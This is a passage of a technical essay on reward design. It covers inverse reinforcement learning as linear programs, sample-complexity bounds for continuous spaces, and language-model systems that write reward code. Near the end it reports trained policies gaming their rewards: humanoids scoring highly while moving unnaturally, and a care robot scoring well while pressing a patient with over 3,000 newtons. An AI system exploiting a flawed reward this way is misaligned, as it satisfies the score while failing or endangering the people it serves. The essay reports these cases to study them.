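If Vᵢ(π) is the value π would have with φᵢ as the reward, then V(π) is the sum of αᵢVᵢ(π) over i. The only unknowns are the n weights, and the constraints are linear in them.

There are still too many constraints, so the method imposes them only at a sample of states. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) list two further changes: the program penalises violations instead of forbidding them, in case no choice of weights makes the policy optimal, and it bounds the weights. It therefore always returns some reward function. A bad result could mean that the features are too poor or the task is impossible. Even if the result is good, the constraints may not hold at states outside the sample.

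Restricting the reward to certain features can make an otherwise easy task impossible to express. In the original two-state example, suppose the reward may depend on the action but not on the state. Since π₁₂ takes a₁ in s₀, it can be optimal only if a₁ earns at least as much as a₂. Since it takes a₂ in s₁, a₂ must also earn at least as much as a₁. The two rewards must then be equal, so all four policies tie.

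*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) gives a general condition under which only the zero reward is left: no hyperplane separates the features of the expert's actions from those of the other actions, with all the states at a given time step pooled together. Pooling makes this condition too broad, and it should instead compare actions within each state. Suppose a single feature equals 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one in one state, and 3 and 2 in another. No threshold separates 1 and 3 from 0 and 2, but a weight of 1 makes the right action better in both states.

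### From duality to a tolerated error

*Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest treatment of continuous states and actions. It infers a cost function (a negative reward) from an expert's behaviour, but the mathematics also applies to a policy that Alice has chosen herself. It assumes that the state and action spaces are closed and bounded, and that costs and transition probabilities change gradually from one point to the next (Lipschitz continuity).

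Let u be a function that assigns a number to each state, and define the excess cost of an action as

A(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E[u(s′)] − u(s),

where s′ is the next state. If u(s) is the lowest achievable cost from s, then A(s, a) is the extra long-run cost of taking a once and acting optimally afterwards. The target policy is optimal for c exactly when some u satisfies two conditions:

- A(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action;
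- the integral of A over the target's visitation measure is 0.

The reason is that integrating A over any policy's visitation measure gives, by the flow equations, that policy's total cost minus the average of u over starting states. The first condition therefore means that no policy has a total cost below this average, and the second means that the target's total cost equals it. These are the continuous versions of the duality conditions for finite environments, and they are also linear and permit ties.

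The program is useful mainly when Alice has to build the cost from a limited set of features. If she may use any cost function, she can set c(s, a) to the distance from (s, a) to the nearest pair, or limit of pairs, in which the action is the one the target policy takes in that state. Both conditions then hold with u = 0. This cost is the continuous version of a reward that gives 0 to allowed actions and −1 to the rest, and like that reward it just copies the policy.

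With limited features, an exact solution may not exist. Kamoutsi and colleagues therefore allow A(s, a) to be as low as −ε, and its integral over the target's visits to be as high as ε. Discounted visits sum to 1/(1 − γ), so another policy can now cost up to ε/(1 − γ) less than the average of u, while the target can cost up to ε more. The target's cost is therefore within

ε + ε/(1 − γ) = ε (2 − γ)/(1 − γ)

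of the minimum. The converse holds as well: if the target is this close to optimal, some u satisfies the relaxed conditions.

The factor (2 − γ)/(1 − γ) is 3 at γ = 0.5, 21 at γ = 0.95 and 101 at γ = 0.99. With a tolerance of 0.1 at γ = 0.95, the target may be up to 2.1 worse than the best policy.

This program minimises ε because it is a tolerated error, whereas ε in Alice's finite program was a guaranteed gap to be maximised. Even an ε of 0 doesn't guarantee that the target outperforms any alternative.

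### Making the program finite

A constant cost function satisfies both conditions because it makes every policy optimal. To exclude constant costs, Kamoutsi and colleagues add a normalisation constraint that the integral of A over the whole state-action space must equal 1. They argue that a constant cost forces A to be 0 everywhere, but this is true only if the agent can reach every part of the state space from the start. Otherwise, lowering u in an unreachable region makes A positive there, so a constant cost can satisfy the constraint. The constraint also allows costs that penalise wrong actions in some states but not in others, so if Alice needs strict comparisons, she has to check them separately.

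The next step is to write the cost c and the function u as weighted sums of chosen basis functions, with a bound θ on the sum of the absolute weights. With n_c basis functions for c and n_u for u, the unknowns are the n_c + n_u weights and ε. The smallest achievable ε is at most a constant times the error in approximating some true cost function and its value function with the chosen basis. Kamoutsi and colleagues read a large ε as a sign that more basis functions are needed, since a suitable cost function may still exist.

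The condition A(s, a) ≥ −ε still has to hold at infinitely many points. The program therefore draws N state-action pairs at random and imposes the condition only there, which leaves an ordinary linear program. This is known as the scenario approach, and its guarantee takes two steps:

1. With enough samples, the solution very probably violates the condition only on a small fraction of all pairs. The number of samples needed depends on the number of unknowns.

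2. The condition changes gradually from point to point. If L is the fastest it can change per unit of distance, a violation larger than some tolerance at one point implies smaller violations everywhere within tolerance/L of it. If that neighbourhood is larger than the fraction from the first step, such a violation can't occur.

Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the relaxed conditions hold everywhere with the program's ε plus the chosen tolerance.

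### The cost of more dimensions

The second step requires many more pairs in high-dimensional problems, because the size of a neighbourhood scales as its radius raised to the total number of state and action dimensions. Suppose every state and action variable ranges from 0 to 1, the sampling is uniform, L is 10, and there are 13 unknowns. For a tolerance of 0.1 with 95% confidence, the bound requires about 413,000 pairs when the state and the action are each one number, and about 20 billion when each is two numbers.

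The factor (2 − γ)/(1 − γ) makes this worse. At γ = 0.95 the factor is 21, so limiting the tolerance's contribution to the target's shortfall to 0.1 requires a tolerance of 0.1/21. In the one-number case, this 21-fold reduction multiplies the number of pairs by about 441.

Kamoutsi and colleagues suggest that sampling the states the expert visits might scale better, and leave this to future research. This could be risky for a designer, because a bad policy may exploit states that the target policy never visits, which such a sample would miss.

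If the transition probabilities and the expert's policy are also unknown, the program replaces each expectation with a sample average. (As printed, its average of u over next states omits the discount γ.) The number of expert trajectories required grows in proportion to

θ² n_c ln(8n_c/δ) / ((1 − γ)² × tolerance²),

so moving from γ = 0.95 to γ = 0.99 multiplies it by 25. Each trajectory must last ln(2/tolerance)/(1 − γ) steps, or about 60 steps for a tolerance of 0.1 at γ = 0.95. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in either formula. It enters through the number of state-action pairs, each of which also needs its own sample of next states.

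The paper's experiment uses a control problem with one state variable and one action variable, both between −10 and 10. The next state is −1.5 times the current state, plus the action, plus random noise. The true cost is s² + a², and γ is 0.99. Kamoutsi and colleagues used nine basis functions for the cost and three for u, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times.

As N grew, the learned cost function more often met the relaxed conditions, and the gap between the expert's cost and the lowest possible cost shrank. Far fewer samples were enough than the theory requires. With unknown transitions, the program needed many more pairs to reach the same confidence. (The text also says that success became more likely as the tolerance decreased, which must be the wrong way round, because a larger tolerance is easier to meet.)

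This test was favourable because the nine basis functions included both s² and a², so the program could represent the true cost exactly. A designer who has to guess the features would probably do worse.

### Keeping a margin in every state

Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021) stay closer to Alice's finite program in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*. States are numbers between −1 and 1, there are finitely many actions, and the reward depends only on the state. They know the target policy, which always takes a₁, but have to estimate the transition probabilities from samples.

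One method represents both the reward and the transition probabilities as infinite sums of basis functions, such as sines and cosines, and keeps the first k terms. The action gap at any state is then linear in the reward's coefficients. A linear program minimises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values while requiring a gap of at least 1 at every grid point. A grid parameter of 0.05 and three actions give 40 grid points and 80 constraints.

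The guarantee requires a positive margin, which Dexter and colleagues call β-separability. Some reward whose coefficients have absolute values summing to 1 must give a₁ an advantage of at least β in every state. If the advantage changes by at most ρ per unit of distance, it can fall by at most cρ between a state and the nearest grid point, where c is the grid parameter. The grid is therefore fine enough if β > cρ and the estimates are accurate enough. The number of transition samples needed grows in proportion to k² log(k/δ)/(β − cρ)².

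Even a margin measured in each state falls to 0 if the target switches between actions, because an advantage of a₁ over a₂ that changes continuously from positive to negative must be 0 at the boundary. Relabelling the actions so that the target always takes "a₁" usually doesn't help, because the method needs smooth transition probabilities and the relabelled ones usually jump at the boundary.

The theorem also covers fewer cases than it seems to. It requires the matrix of transition coefficients to have a norm below 1/(2γ). Because the probabilities of all possible next states sum to 1, this norm is at least 1 when the basis is orthonormal and includes a constant function, so the condition can then hold only if γ is below ½. The experiments used γ = 0.7, which puts the limit at about 0.71, and a norm bound of 1.45. Their success is therefore evidence that the method works outside the theorem's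 guarantee.

Adding dimensions is a problem here too, since forty points along each dimension make about 4.1 billion points in six dimensions. Dexter and colleagues avoid this growth when the state splits into parts that move independently given the action, by solving each part separately and adding up the rewards. But the same action has to be the best choice for every part, which is a strong requirement for a robot whose joints affect one another.

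### Is the continuous problem provably hard?

There appears to be no published hardness result for reward design in continuous environments in general. The numbers of samples above are sufficient for particular methods, but nobody has shown that every method needs that many. Dexter and colleagues give a plausible argument, though not a proof, that exponential growth with dimension is unlikely to be avoidable in general. A state made of d variables with n values each has nᵈ possible values, and its transition probabilities can be arbitrary.

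The nearest formal result is by Lazzati and colleagues (2024), who study linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in known features. They prove that the number of expert observations needed to reliably estimate the whole feasible reward set is at least proportional to the number of states, so reliable estimation is impossible with infinitely many states.

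The bound comes from not knowing what the expert does, so it doesn't apply to Alice. When the policy is known, the same paper gives an algorithm that needs on the order of

H⁵ d (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

episodes, up to logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps per episode, d the number of features and ε the accuracy. The number of states does not appear.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, extend the lower bound to other kinds of function approximation and to experts who are not optimal. They also replace the yes-or-no test of whether a reward explains the expert with a measure of how far the expert's value falls below the best achievable value under that reward. This is the same shortfall that Kamoutsi and colleagues tolerate. Alice could use it to check a proposed reward without listing any policies, but a constant reward always gives zero shortfall, so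 she would also have to check that the bad policies do worse.

### Reward functions written by language models

For large simulated environments, many researchers now have a language model write the reward function as computer code. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, define the aim as finding a reward function R that maximises

S(L(E, R), I).

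Here I is an instruction such as "push the package to the target", L(E, R) is the policy that a learning algorithm produces in environment E with reward R, and S scores how well that policy follows the instruction.

This covers much that Alice's program leaves out. The task can be stated in an ordinary sentence, and a simulator supplies the transition probabilities, so nobody has to write them down. The score also depends on what the agent learns, which the theorems of Abel and colleagues don't consider.

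*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the loop that most of these systems share. A model generates several reward functions, and the system may discard some after a quick check. The system then trains a policy on each remaining reward function, evaluates the policies, keeps the best reward function and has the model improve it. In one round on a button-pressing robot task, policies trained on eight generated reward functions had success rates from 0% to 89%.

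A system called CARD stores trajectories from earlier rounds and tests whether a new reward ranks the successful ones above the failures, which resembles a trajectory ordering. This quick check can reject a bad reward before any training, but it can't show whether a better one exists.

The systems differ mainly in the feedback they give the model. Eureka, an influential early system, gives it numerical statistics from training. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, a humanoid robot trained with Eureka threw a package to its destination instead of pushing it. Their system breaks the instruction into subtasks, and a model that can interpret images checks the trained policy and identifies which subtasks failed. On 12 tabletop tasks, it reached a success rate of 0.90 and an alignment score of 0.95, where alignment means following the instruction as intended. On four humanoid tasks, its success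 rate was comparable to Eureka's and its alignment was higher. A second model scored alignment from videos, so the evaluation could have the same weaknesses as the feedback.

The method requires a lot of computation. Each humanoid task took about 400 million simulation steps, with five rounds of eight rewards and 10 million steps per policy.

*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds the reward as a weighted sum of reusable code modules. After each round, the system keeps modules from successful rewards, but returns to the previous collection of modules if every new version does much worse than the best so far. It sets the weights partly from the language model's assessment and partly from how closely each module's reward tracked performance during training. On 17 simulated tasks, it outperformed earlier systems by 25.2% in locomotion and 6.6% in manipulation.

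More elaborate methods aren't reliably better. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six published methods under matched conditions and tests 30 individual design choices. Only four of the 30 clearly helped. Two simple combinations of such choices ranked first and second overall.

A policy can also score highly while behaving wrongly. Two of the paper's authors watched videos of trained policies, including 67 from a humanoid benchmark. Nine of those 67 reached at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but the two raters judged all nine unnatural. A hand-written policy that hopped facing backwards scored about as well. In a simulated care task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's arm, although at one point it pressed with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Whoever writes the scoring function S therefore faces the same problem Alice faced with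 her reward.

These systems return the best reward they have found, however poor, without testing whether a suitable one exists. If the best policy fails, the model may not have found the right reward, the learning algorithm may have failed with a good one, or no reward of the permitted kind may work. For example, no Markov reward works for XOR in the two-state example. Alice's linear program shows this in one run, but a language model could keep proposing Markov rewards forever.

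She could recover part of that test when the reward is a weighted sum of modules. She can list a few policies she wants to rank, run each in the simulator, and estimate its expected discounted total for each module. These totals replace the visitation vectors in the usual program, and the weights are the unknowns. If the largest ε is 0, allowing for sampling error, no weighting of those modules produces her ranking, and the language model has to write new modules. If it is positive, the weights produce her ranking of the listed policies, but an unlisted policy could still score higher.
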